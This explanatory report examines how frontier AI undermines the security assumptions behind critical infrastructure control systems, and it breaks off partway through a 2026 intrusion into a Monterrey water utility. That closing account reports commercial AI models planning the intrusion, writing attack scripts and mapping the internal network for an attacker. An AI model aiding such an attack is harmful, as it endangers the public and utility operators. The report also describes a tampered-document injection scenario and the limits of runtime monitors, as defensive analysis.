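# How frontier AI systems change the security assumptions that critical infrastructure was built on

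## What did the security of critical infrastructure take for granted?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. It includes electricity grids, water utilities, railways, payment networks, hospitals and telecommunications. Many of these systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as pumping water or switching power. Office computing, which handles email, invoices and customer records, is called information technology (IT).

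Engineers secured OT over several decades, based on assumptions about how equipment, networks and people behave. Those assumptions were mostly reasonable. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, now puts pressure on them because attackers can use it and operators are adding it to their own systems. To judge how much pressure, we need to know what the assumptions were and which defences depend on them, which is easiest to see at a site with no AI.

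### From the water tank to the head office

A pumping station might lift drinking water into a tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs fixed logic. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level that the utility wants. It starts a pump motor when the water drops too far below the set point and stops it when the reading has risen again. Engineers call this a control loop, and it runs without anyone at the utility having to act. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives cycle times for such loops that range from milliseconds to minutes.

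The utility probably has dozens of stations and doesn't want to staff each one, so the controller also reports to a control centre by radio, telephone line or fibre. There, software for supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects readings from every site, shows them to an operator on a screen and sends commands back. The SCADA server might poll each station every 5 seconds or every 60. The operator can raise the set point before a hot afternoon or stop a pump for repair, and an alarm sounds when a value leaves its acceptable range. Another server, the historian, stores the readings for months and years. Data then pass from the historian to the business network, where planners use them to estimate next year's electricity bill.

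That last step crosses from OT into IT, where operating constraints are different. Staff can reboot an office computer that misbehaves, but they often cannot reboot a controller that is running a process, and they have to plan any outage days or weeks ahead. Office hardware lasts three to five years, while OT hardware lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, which leaves old machines running operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Some of these machines lack the computing power for encryption. An IT department worries first about the confidentiality and integrity of data, while a water utility worries first about somebody getting hurt and then about keeping the water flowing. Stouffer and colleagues write, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

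### Levels, zones and the last line of defence

Engineers usually draw a site like this as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes the model as still widely accepted. In its version, level 0 holds the field devices, here the tank sensor and the pump motor. Level 1 holds the controller, level 2 holds SCADA and the operator's screen, and level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

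The drawing becomes useful when somebody turns it into firewall rules. Stouffer and colleagues recommend that firewalls permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a planner's laptop at level 4 cannot connect directly to the SCADA server at level 2 or to the controller beneath it. Many sites also put a buffer network, called a "demilitarised zone", between office and plant to keep traffic from passing straight through. A stricter option is the unidirectional gateway, which lets data out of the plant but not in. All of these are forms of segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones with few, guarded connections so that a breach in one does not reach the others.

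The Purdue model sorts equipment by function, while IEC 62443, the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of standards on industrial security, groups it into zones by risk. The standards call the communications between zones "conduits". The owner assesses each zone and conduit and assigns it a target security level, and one part of the series (62443-3-3) sets out the technical requirements that a control system then has to meet. Two pumping stations at the same Purdue level can end up in different zones, because a station inside a guarded treatment works deserves more trust than a padlocked one in a field that reports over a public cellular network.

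These guarded boundaries matter a great deal because there is often little security behind them. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in 2024 with partners from eight other countries, warns that critical control messages commonly travel with little or no protection. Almost any device on the network, including a printer, may be able to read them and inject messages of its own.

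Safety systems act when something has gone wrong, whatever the cause. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites have them. A pumping station may have only a pressure switch that cuts the motor. A safety system is valuable because it is independent. A fault in the ordinary controls should not affect it, so engineers historically kept it physically separate, with no connection to the rest of the plant. Some newer products combine control and safety in one device or let the two exchange data. The discipline of functional safety, in which engineers use failure rates to show that a protective system will work when needed, developed around this kind of equipment.

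The counterpart for electrical equipment is the protective relay, which monitors current and voltage and opens a breaker when they go outside set limits. One relay may protect the pump motor, and many more protect the lines and transformers of the grid that supplies it. A relay is typically programmed locally and can act without instructions from the control centre. An operator could not respond in the fraction of a second that a short circuit allows.

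### Four assumptions

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists four assumptions on which the operators of critical infrastructure built their security: bounded behaviour, segmented networks, stable procedures and human-paced decision making. The review covers them in a single sentence, so this section works out what each one means at a pumping station and which controls would fail if it no longer held.

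| Assumption | At the pumping station | Controls that rest on it | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | The controller gives the same output for the same readings, and breaks in ways that engineers expect | Alarm limits, trip thresholds, testing before installation, monitoring that flags unusual traffic | Tests no longer cover what the equipment may do, and the limits may sit in the wrong places |
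| Segmented networks | Nothing in the office reaches the controller except through a guarded connection | Firewalls between levels, one-way gateways, trust in unencrypted control messages | An intruder with an office account can read and send commands to the pumps |
| Stable procedures | The configuration that engineers tested last year is the one now running | Change approval, scheduled updates, asset lists, backups, recovery plans | Staff defend or restore a system that no longer exists in that form |
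| Human-paced decisions | The operator has time to read an alarm, telephone the site and choose what to do | Alarm handling, approvals, escalation, the switch to manual operation | The consequence arrives before the decision |

The assumption of bounded behaviour extends beyond the controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the security products an operator installs may also have to be deterministic and predictable, with failures that occur "in an expected and manageable way". Network monitoring relies on predictability too, because OT traffic is far more repetitive than office traffic and a message that does not fit the pattern stands out. When an operator can no longer vouch for how equipment will behave, even sending staff to a site becomes a difficult decision. The agency asks operators whether they would do so if the site's safety depended on correct software and they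 knew an intruder had been on the network. Paying a ransom is often not an option at such a site, because nobody can quickly verify that the whole system is back in a safe state.

The stability of critical infrastructure has always helped attackers as well as engineers. Engineering data, such as which network address belongs to a circuit breaker, are unlikely to change in five years and may stay the same for 20 or more. Engineers can therefore test thoroughly and write procedures that stay correct. Stolen drawings also stay useful to an attacker, who can build and test malware against a target that will still look the same when the malware is ready.

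Machines in these plants have outpaced people for as long as there have been relays, so the assumption about human pace applied only to decisions that needed judgement. Stouffer and colleagues note that some timing requirements are beyond people, which makes automatic controllers necessary, and that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations. Operators relied on a division of labour in which machines made fast, simple decisions that engineers had fixed in advance, and people made the slower ones that needed judgement, such as whether to shut down a treatment works because of an odd reading. If things went badly, a well-designed plant could step down from full automation to a mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation.

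The CSIRO review gives two slightly different versions of this list of four. Its introduction includes stable procedures, while its abstract instead includes "component transparency", the ability to know what a system consists of. The two are related, because an engineer can only approve a change to a component if somebody can tell them what is inside it, but an operator could lose either one without losing the other.

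### Failures before frontier AI

None of these four assumptions was ever wholly true. OT once ran on proprietary protocols in isolated networks, but cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links have been replacing those for years, leaving the networks much less isolated. Connections between companies reduce that isolation further. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that a transmission company's link to a 5-megawatt solar farm is as useful to an attacker as its link to a 2-gigawatt power station. Engineers also often carry out remote maintenance without telling anyone on site, so field staff learn to ignore a mouse pointer moving by itself, even though an attacker could be moving it.

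Stuxnet is the standard counterexample to the assumption of bounded behaviour. The malware changed the code on the controllers of a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and hid the changes from the plant's operators. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate payloads, a larger and more complex one meant to damage centrifuge rotors through excess pressure, and a simpler, later one that manipulated the rotors' speed. Even with unlimited time, operators would have had little to react to, because their screens no longer showed what the machines were doing. The attack also required detailed knowledge of that particular plant. The scarcity of such expertise has protected much infrastructure, although no list of controls includes it.

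On 23 December 2015, equipment at three regional power companies in Ukraine carried out commands sent by attackers, who struck the companies within 30 minutes of one another. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial systems, the attackers used legitimate credentials, obtained by unknown means, to open breakers remotely and cut off more than 225,000 customers. The US government attributed the campaign to Russian state actors in July 2021, in an update to CISA's public alert of the same title. Idaho National Laboratory had destroyed a diesel generator in a simulated cyberattack in 2007, but the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University describes the Ukrainian event as the first publicly acknowledged power outage from a cyberattack. Segmentation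 failed because outsiders reached the controls by a route meant for staff. The companies were still able to switch to manual operation, and the outage lasted less than 10 hours.

### What kind of thing frontier AI is

Thapa and colleagues use "frontier AI" for large-scale, general-purpose systems whose abilities carry over from one task to another. They distinguish it from narrow AI because it adapts to context, draws on many kinds of information at once, uses external tools, and can support work that runs partly or fully without a person. Industry has long used narrow AI, including statistical models and machine learning, to forecast demand and predict bearing wear. Some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies on the spot.

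A large language model takes a request in ordinary language and generates a response. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same output. In an AI agent, a model also plans steps and carries them out through software tools. If an engineer at the pumping station asks a language model why pump 2 keeps tripping, the model writes a paragraph, and the engineer reads it and decides what to do. An agent with the right access could query the historian, look up the pump's manual, draft a new set point and submit it for approval, or apply it directly if approval is not required.

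CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning typically at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, the business network, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. As of December 2025, then, language models do not ordinarily control physical equipment such as dams. The more realistic concern is that they influence the plant indirectly, through the advice, code, work orders and analyses that pass to it from the business network.

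Thapa and colleagues list four properties that challenge the old assumptions: probabilistic behaviour, opaque dependencies, automated tool use and machine-speed decision cycles. They do not match each property to a specific assumption, and any such matching is loose, but the main connections are clear.

The variable output of AI models conflicts with the assumption that a component's behaviour is bounded. A controller with known logic has a finite set of responses that an engineer can test, but a model that accepts any text has no comparable set.

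An AI agent's tools can weaken network segmentation because each one connects the agent to another system. An agent that can read office email, search a vendor's website and query plant data links systems that the firewall rules were supposed to keep apart. It may do this with legitimate permissions, so it breaks no firewall rule and nothing looks like an intrusion.

Opaque dependencies undermine the assumption that procedures stay stable, and even more the assumption that operators know what their components contain. An operator who rents a model from a vendor may be unable to see its training data or the other software it relies on, and the vendor may update it on its own schedule. When staff use AI tools without approval, known as shadow AI, they introduce further changes that no procedure records.

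Critical infrastructure relied on a division of labour between fast machines and slow people. A relay could act quickly because its task was narrow, while people handled the tasks that required judgement. AI agents break down this division because they can do some of those tasks quickly, and nobody designed approval chains for machines that can do that.

An attacker's AI can weaken some of the same assumptions even at a utility that has bought no AI. It may shorten the time between the first probe and the damage, and reduce the expertise an attack requires. Thapa and colleagues judge the evidence to be strongest for AI that assists attackers or works semi-autonomously, and say that an effective attack on OT still depends on knowledge of the protocols, the physical process and the particular site.

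### The CSIRO framework and the evidence under it

Thapa and colleagues sort AI risks by mechanism into five "risk dynamics", whereas catalogues of AI risk usually sort by type of attack, stage in a system's life or asset at stake. Capability emergence covers the new things that attackers and defenders can do. Infiltration pathways are the routes by which someone compromises data, models or suppliers upstream of the operator. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure from one system to others, for instance through a model that several operators share. Control authority concerns whether the staff, the AI or an intruder actually determines the outcome when a system is under stress. Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover.

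The review explains this change of view with an invented example. A transmission company deploys a vendor's AI assistant to help with incidents and maintenance planning. Someone tampers with a document source that the assistant reads, and during a tense shift the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but appears to follow normal procedure. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, and nobody is sure whether the vendor or the company should respond. A conventional catalogue would list these events as data poisoning, prompt injection (text placed in material that a model reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions) and operator error. Those labels would be correct, but none would explain the size of the result. The example is plausible, but the review presents no real incident that followed this course from start to finish.

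The framework is based on a literature review. The CSIRO team searched academic databases, government reports and industry papers from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. That is a high share for a review of this sort, which suggests that much of the selection took place before the count began. The team then read the sources against 50 questions, ten for each dimension, and condensed the answers into 21 categories. A source could count towards several dimensions, and 157 sources bear on capability emergence, 65 on infiltration pathways, 40 on control authority, 35 on response capacity and only 23 on cross-system propagation. The cascades that would do the most damage therefore have the least evidence behind them. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the counts reflect how much has been written about each dimension, not how often such events happen.

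The review also acknowledges that its coding involved judgement, that choosing five dimensions in advance may have hidden findings that do not fit them, and that some of its sources are preprints, as is the review itself. It describes a mismatch that affects nearly everything written on the subject. Researchers tend to test AI defences offline, on models they can inspect, within clear system boundaries, but operators run their systems continuously, with old equipment, partial visibility and AI components that a vendor controls. A defence that works in the laboratory may therefore need access or downtime that a water utility cannot provide.

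The corpus also predates the models that developers released in spring 2026, because the structured search closed in January of that year. This matters least for the descriptions of relays and approval chains, which change slowly, and most for the estimates of what attackers can do with AI, where the review has the most sources and those sources go out of date fastest.

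## Can a system with variable outputs be given reliable limits?

The controller at the pumping station repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. If the program is written to start the pump when the water level falls below 2 metres, a reading of 1.9 metres will start the pump today and in ten years. The output depends only on the readings and a few values kept from earlier scans, such as a running timer, so an engineer can work out which cases matter and test them.

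A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has no line of code that sets a limit such as 2 metres. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which becomes part of the input for the next position. A 300-word answer takes several hundred picks, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

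### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random according to its probability. If the model gives "open" a probability of 70% and "close" 30%, roughly three in ten answers will be "close". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

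In practice, always choosing the highest-scoring token usually doesn't make a model's output repeatable, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example: with three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. A server that handles many users groups their requests into batches, and it may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

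The lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42 with the better of two versions, neither of which the lab had optimised much.

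Even at temperature zero, a model's outputs can vary enough to change whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across those setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation almost disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They attributed the variation partly to the order in which parallel threads run, while Thinking Machines Lab argues that batch size is the real cause. The disagreement matters to a utility because it could control batch size on its own servers but not on a vendor's. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes batch-dependent changes at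 temperature zero as large enough to invalidate whole evaluations.

A model's outputs also vary with the wording of its input, even when the arithmetic is fixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or stray spaces, or by paraphrasing. The most damaging word-level change lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by an average of 9.3. These figures may overstate the effect of wording, because the team ran each test once and could not separate that effect from run-to-run variation. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and both models date from 2025. Still, control-room logs are full of abbreviations and typing errors, and it is hard to claim reliable limits for a model that loses several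 points because of a typo.

### Why repeatable output can still be wrong

If a utility makes a model fully repeatable, it gets the same answer whenever it sends exactly the same characters, but it rarely does so because each new message carries its own time stamp and readings. In a related case, *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that some models ranking genes from experimental data gave highly stable lists when the same prompt was repeated, but a small change in wording could replace most of the list.

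Ordinary controllers can also be repeatably wrong if their programs contain mistakes. But an engineer can infer more about the next case from one correct test of a controller than from one correct test of a language model. If the controller starts the pump at 1.9 metres and at 1.7, it will start it at 1.8, because the same line of the program applies. Nobody can identify the corresponding line in a language model. A correct answer about one pump fault is only weak evidence about a fault that the training data never described, and operators most want help with unfamiliar faults.

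### How functional safety puts a number on a limit

Functional safety allows for imperfect equipment by limiting how often a protective function may fail when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on the subject, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand.

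| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free independent trials needed to support the upper limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The last column follows from simple probability. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance drops just below 5% after 2,995 trials, so a system that bad would very probably have failed by then. After about 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials. For small *p*, the required number is close to 3 divided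 by *p*. A single failure raises it to about 4.7 divided by *p*, or some 4,700 trials for the 1-in-1,000 claim.

Engineers rarely establish an integrity level this way. The probabilities in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, for which manufacturers keep records. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions arise. The standard therefore sets out methods for designing, reviewing and testing software, with stricter requirements at each higher level. These methods depend on a reviewer being able to follow the software's logic. Reviewers largely can't do this with a language model, so engineers have to rely on trials.

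The trials must be independent and come from the conditions the system will later face. Both requirements are easy to violate. Suppose a test of 3,000 grid situations consists of 60 summer afternoons with 50 small variations of each. If the model handles all the variations of any one afternoon alike, the test amounts to 60 trials, and 60 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 20. Past results also stop applying when conditions change, for example when a heatwave arrives, a solar farm connects to the line, or the vendor replaces the model with a new version.

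Deliberate manipulation undermines the calculation more than any of these. A model that fails on 1 input in 100,000 has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 random trials. But an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can send it at any time, perhaps through prompt injection, and during the attack the failure rate may be close to 100%. The rarity of bad inputs protects a plant from accidents because nobody is choosing the inputs, but it only makes an attacker search longer.

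### Tests on power grids and controller code

Researchers have begun to evaluate language models on engineering tasks of this kind, but so far only in simulations and tests of code, not in a working plant.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on repairing failed power-flow calculations. A power-flow calculation works out the voltages across a grid from a given pattern of generation and demand. Sometimes it doesn't converge on a solution, and an engineer has to find out why. The benchmark has 46 cases on each of two standard test grids, all created by raising demand in one area until the grid ran short of reactive power, which it needs to hold up its voltage. The models could adjust generator voltages, transformer settings and devices that supply or absorb reactive power, one small step at a time. In one arrangement, a chatbot proposed all its steps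 without testing them. In another, a single agent could try each step in the simulator first. In the third, three agents with different roles shared the work.

Access to the simulator made a large difference. On the smaller grid, with 89 nodes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of cases as a chatbot and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8%. As single agents with access to the simulator, both solved all 46 cases. Adding roles didn't help them and hurt some weaker models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 63.0% as a single agent to 15.2% in the three-role version, apparently because it often failed to return its decisions in the required format.

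A perfect score of 46 successes in a row is only enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 16. Even that assumes a random sample, but Mansutti and colleagues picked these cases for variety, and they ran each configuration once. Their test for success did not include voltage, which they report separately, so a case could count as solved while some nodes were outside the normal voltage band. More trials would be affordable, since GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.47 a case as a single agent on this grid, or roughly $1,400 for 3,000 cases. It would be harder to find 3,000 situations that are independent of one another and resemble next year's grid.

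A language model can also write the controller's program and then take no further part. The finished program is fixed logic, which avoids the problem of variable output, but it may still be wrong. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six models write programs for 100 simulated tasks, such as gripping a part and lifting it, or coordinating two jobs that share equipment. Each model wrote three sets of programs, without tools or a chance to correct its work. The researchers ran each program under several operating conditions, 473 cases in all, and checked separately whether it finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule.

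| Model | Easy cases completed (motion / handling) | Hard cases completed (motion / handling) | Hard cases with a safety violation (motion / handling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% / 98% | 16% / 28% | 65% / 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% / 88% | 12% / 22% | 63% / 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% / 100% | 5% / 17% | 75% / 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% / 86% | 0% / 4% | 73% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 66% / 86% | 0% / 2% | 50% / 62% |
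| GPT-4o | 8% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 38% / 57% |

"Motion" tasks require moving devices into position, and "handling" tasks require moving workpieces. Hard tasks involve independent jobs that compete for the same equipment. Across both types, GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of easy cases and 24.5% of hard ones. Kim and colleagues' reference programs passed all 473 cases without a violation, so the hard tasks were solvable.

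Nearly all of GPT-5.5's programs passed a preliminary check of their form and their inputs and outputs, but 37% of the cases run on those programs still ended in a failed task or a safety violation. For an operator, this may be the more worrying figure. In a typical error, the program commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the part, even though every command is legitimate and in the correct order.

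Four more elaborate workflows, which combined GPT-5.5 with different ways of checking its programs, did not consistently improve the results. One produced a program that passed the workflow's own checks but could never finish. The program waited for confirmation that a part had arrived before releasing it, but the part could not arrive until it was released. The generated checks contained the same error, so they did not catch it. This is a small example of a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes both the work and its inspection fail.

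*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap on 301 tasks with eight models. The share of programs that behaved correctly when run was 11.9 percentage points below the share that compiled, and the faults included arithmetic and timing errors. A method that added self-testing and repair raised the correct share by 8.7 points over direct generation. Neither benchmark measures what an experienced engineer could achieve with these models' help, and PLCWorld's grippers and conveyors resemble a factory more than a waterworks. But a utility that accepted such programs because they compiled or passed a quick check would install many faults.

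### What the US Energy Department's testbeds measure

The U.S. Department of Energy's office for energy-sector cybersecurity, CESER, has built two test facilities with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that are relevant to the problems of manipulation and changing conditions. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes one of them, Mjölnir, where utilities and vendors can upload models that support energy operations, planning or grid management and run attacks against them. Mjölnir measures how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder compromises it. Users can see how much more robust one model is than another.

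Three months later, in July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, which extends this to language models and agents. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more components, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

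Neither announcement gives any results. Limit discovery can show a utility roughly how hard a scenario must be before a model fails, which helps the utility decide what to let the model do. But it can't by itself supply the probability of failure on demand used in IEC 61508, because nobody knows how often scenarios that hard will occur on the real grid, or whether the model has other limits that the testers never approached.

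### Putting a simple monitor in charge

CISA and its partner agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that it can fabricate plausible but false information. This is the judgement of nine agencies, and they give no failure rate. Given the calculations above, a failure rate low enough to overturn it would be very hard to demonstrate.

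The main reply is to accept the judgement and use the model anyway, through runtime assurance. Engineers leave the complex component unverified and put a small, verified monitor between it and the equipment. The monitor compares measurements and commands with fixed limits. The complex component stays in control while everything is within those limits. When a limit is near, the monitor overrides the component and either hands control to a simple backup controller or shuts the equipment down. Control engineers have used this idea for decades, including in the well-known Simplex architecture. Thapa and colleagues list similar measures (constrained action spaces, runtime monitoring and safe fallback) among the priorities for keeping control of AI in infrastructure.

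An invented example shows how engineers set the limit. An AI agent controls the speed of the pump at the station. The water main can withstand 10 bar and normally carries 6. A separate pressure sensor feeds a monitor, which cuts the motor when the pressure reaches a trip point. In the worst case, with the pump at full speed against a closed valve, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second. The monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the pump takes 2 seconds to stop, so the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05 bar after it crosses the trip point. The sensor may be wrong by 0.2 bar, so the trip point must be no higher than 10 − 1.05 − 0.2 = 8.75 bar. A cautious engineer might choose 8.5.

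That calculation doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Even if the agent were confused or under an attacker's control, the main would still hold, provided that the monitor works and the attacker can't reach the monitor or its sensor. To that extent, engineers can set reliable limits on a system with variable outputs by analyzing the pump and the pipe instead of trying to predict what the language model will do, which they can't.

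The agent's quality still matters, because it determines how often the plant relies on the monitor. Suppose the monitor fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the old controls pushed the pressure to the trip point once in ten years, the monitor would fail about once in 10,000 years. If the agent did so once a month, the monitor would fail about once in 83 years. The table of integrity levels no longer applies at that frequency, because IEC 61508 sets limits per hour of operation for functions that a plant needs more than once a year.

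The monitor also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping the pump protects the main, but a long stop leaves the town without water. A power grid has no comparable safe state, because disconnecting one line shifts its load onto others. CISA and its partners advise operators to make sure they can return any process that uses AI to traditional automation or manual control, so someone has to maintain the old system and remember how to run it.

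Harmful commands inside the permitted range get through. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses a voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. In its example, an agent disconnects a line in a simulated grid, finds two nodes at 1.07 and 1.09, lowers the generator settings and confirms that no violation remains. A monitor with the same band would have caught both nodes, but it would also have accepted a plan that held every node at 0.96, which leaves little room if another line fails. RestoreBench offers some evidence that this matters. Its simulator rejected any step beyond a device's limits, yet most of the chatbots' failures came from permitted steps that left the problem unsolved. At the pumping station, an agent could let the tank run low on the evening of a fire while the pressure stayed at 6 bar.

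Engineers can add rules for the cases they think of, such as a minimum tank level, but each rule makes the monitor larger and harder to verify. Another approach is to simulate a whole plan before carrying it out. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that does this and can reverse its changes, and argues that these features make it suitable for critical infrastructure. The tests used standard model networks, so they don't fully support that claim. In a control room, the check would be only as good as the match between the simulator and the real grid, and reversing a change would not undo a blackout it had already caused.

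The monitor can't catch bad advice to people, because it checks measurements and commands, not conversations. If a language model wrongly attributes a high-pressure alarm to a faulty sensor, the operator may ignore the alarm or raise the trip point to 11 bar, in which case the monitor would enforce the wrong limit. Language models typically run on the business network and affect the plant through the people who read their answers, so the monitor misses much of their current use.

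## Does network separation still hold against attackers who use frontier AI?

Many intrusions into industrial sites begin on the business network. Suppose an attacker steals an office password from the utility that runs the pumping station. Firewalls still separate that account from the controller, but the plant needs openings in them to operate. The historian, a database of plant readings, sends data to the planners, and a contractor logs in from home to look at a faulty pump. An attacker has had to recognise such an opening, understand the equipment behind it and use it before anyone noticed. Network separation has therefore relied on attackers being ignorant and slow, as well as on firewalls.

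### What an intruder had to know

A utility's office network may contain a thousand machines, of which two or three give access to the plant. An intruder has to work out which ones, and then how the industrial software on them behaves. The intruder then has to learn the details of the site, such as which address belongs to pump 2 and which to the chlorine doser. Even then, the intruder may achieve nothing. Stopping the pump while the tank is full has no effect on the town for hours, and running it against a closed valve may only trip the pressure switch and bring a technician to the site.

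Few people know all of these things. Vinayak Godse, chief executive of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, argues in the *Financial Express* that the scarce resource was the process engineer who could predict what a digital action would do to a physical plant, and "rarely the exploit itself". That knowledge was spread across specialists in security, control systems and process engineering, who seldom worked from the same documents. A frontier model can take in the engineering diagrams, vendor manuals, controller programs and historian data together. It can then trace a path from a stolen password to a controller, and perhaps work out what the operators watch and how they investigate odd readings.

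Godse's argument has no test or case behind it, and it applies better to some kinds of knowledge than to others. Manuals for common industrial products are often public, so a model may already have learned from them. Site details are rarely public, but a utility's own file servers usually hold drawings and equipment lists, which a model can read much faster than a person. The consequences of an action are harder to learn, because an attacker can't rehearse on the real plant without risking an alarm. GPT-5.5's poor results on the hard PLCWorld tasks suggest that models are still weak at predicting them, although an agent with tools and a chance to retry might do better.

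How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Stuxnet's designers had to know one plant in detail, while the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 only had to open breakers. The need for process knowledge was always a better barrier against subtle damage than against a crude outage, and a model that lets an attacker find the breakers removes much of the difficulty of causing an outage.

Delay protects a plant because it gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. If the utility reviews its logs once a week, a ten-day intrusion will overlap with at least one review, while a six-hour one has about a 4% chance of doing so (6 of the week's 168 hours).

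Many operators also assumed that nobody would find a forgotten controller with an internet connection. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial route of attack, up from 33% in 2025. In the same survey, 39% reported automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, says AI-enabled scanning has ended the assumption that obscurity keeps devices safe. The survey is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because ordinary software has been scanning the internet for years and someone who sees a scan in a log usually can't tell whether AI ran it. A utility that relies on obscurity is vulnerable to both kinds of scanning.

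### The intrusion at Monterrey

In January 2026, an attacker using AI broke into the office network of a municipal water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, published that May by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the intrusion as part of a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the same unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Another company, Gambit Security, recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the water utility intrusion. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

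The attacker used two commercial services, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing and refining the tools. The GPT models processed the data that came back and wrote it up in Spanish. After the initial break-in, the attacker told Claude to survey the utility's internal network. Claude found a server that carries data between the plant and the office and hosts a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment.

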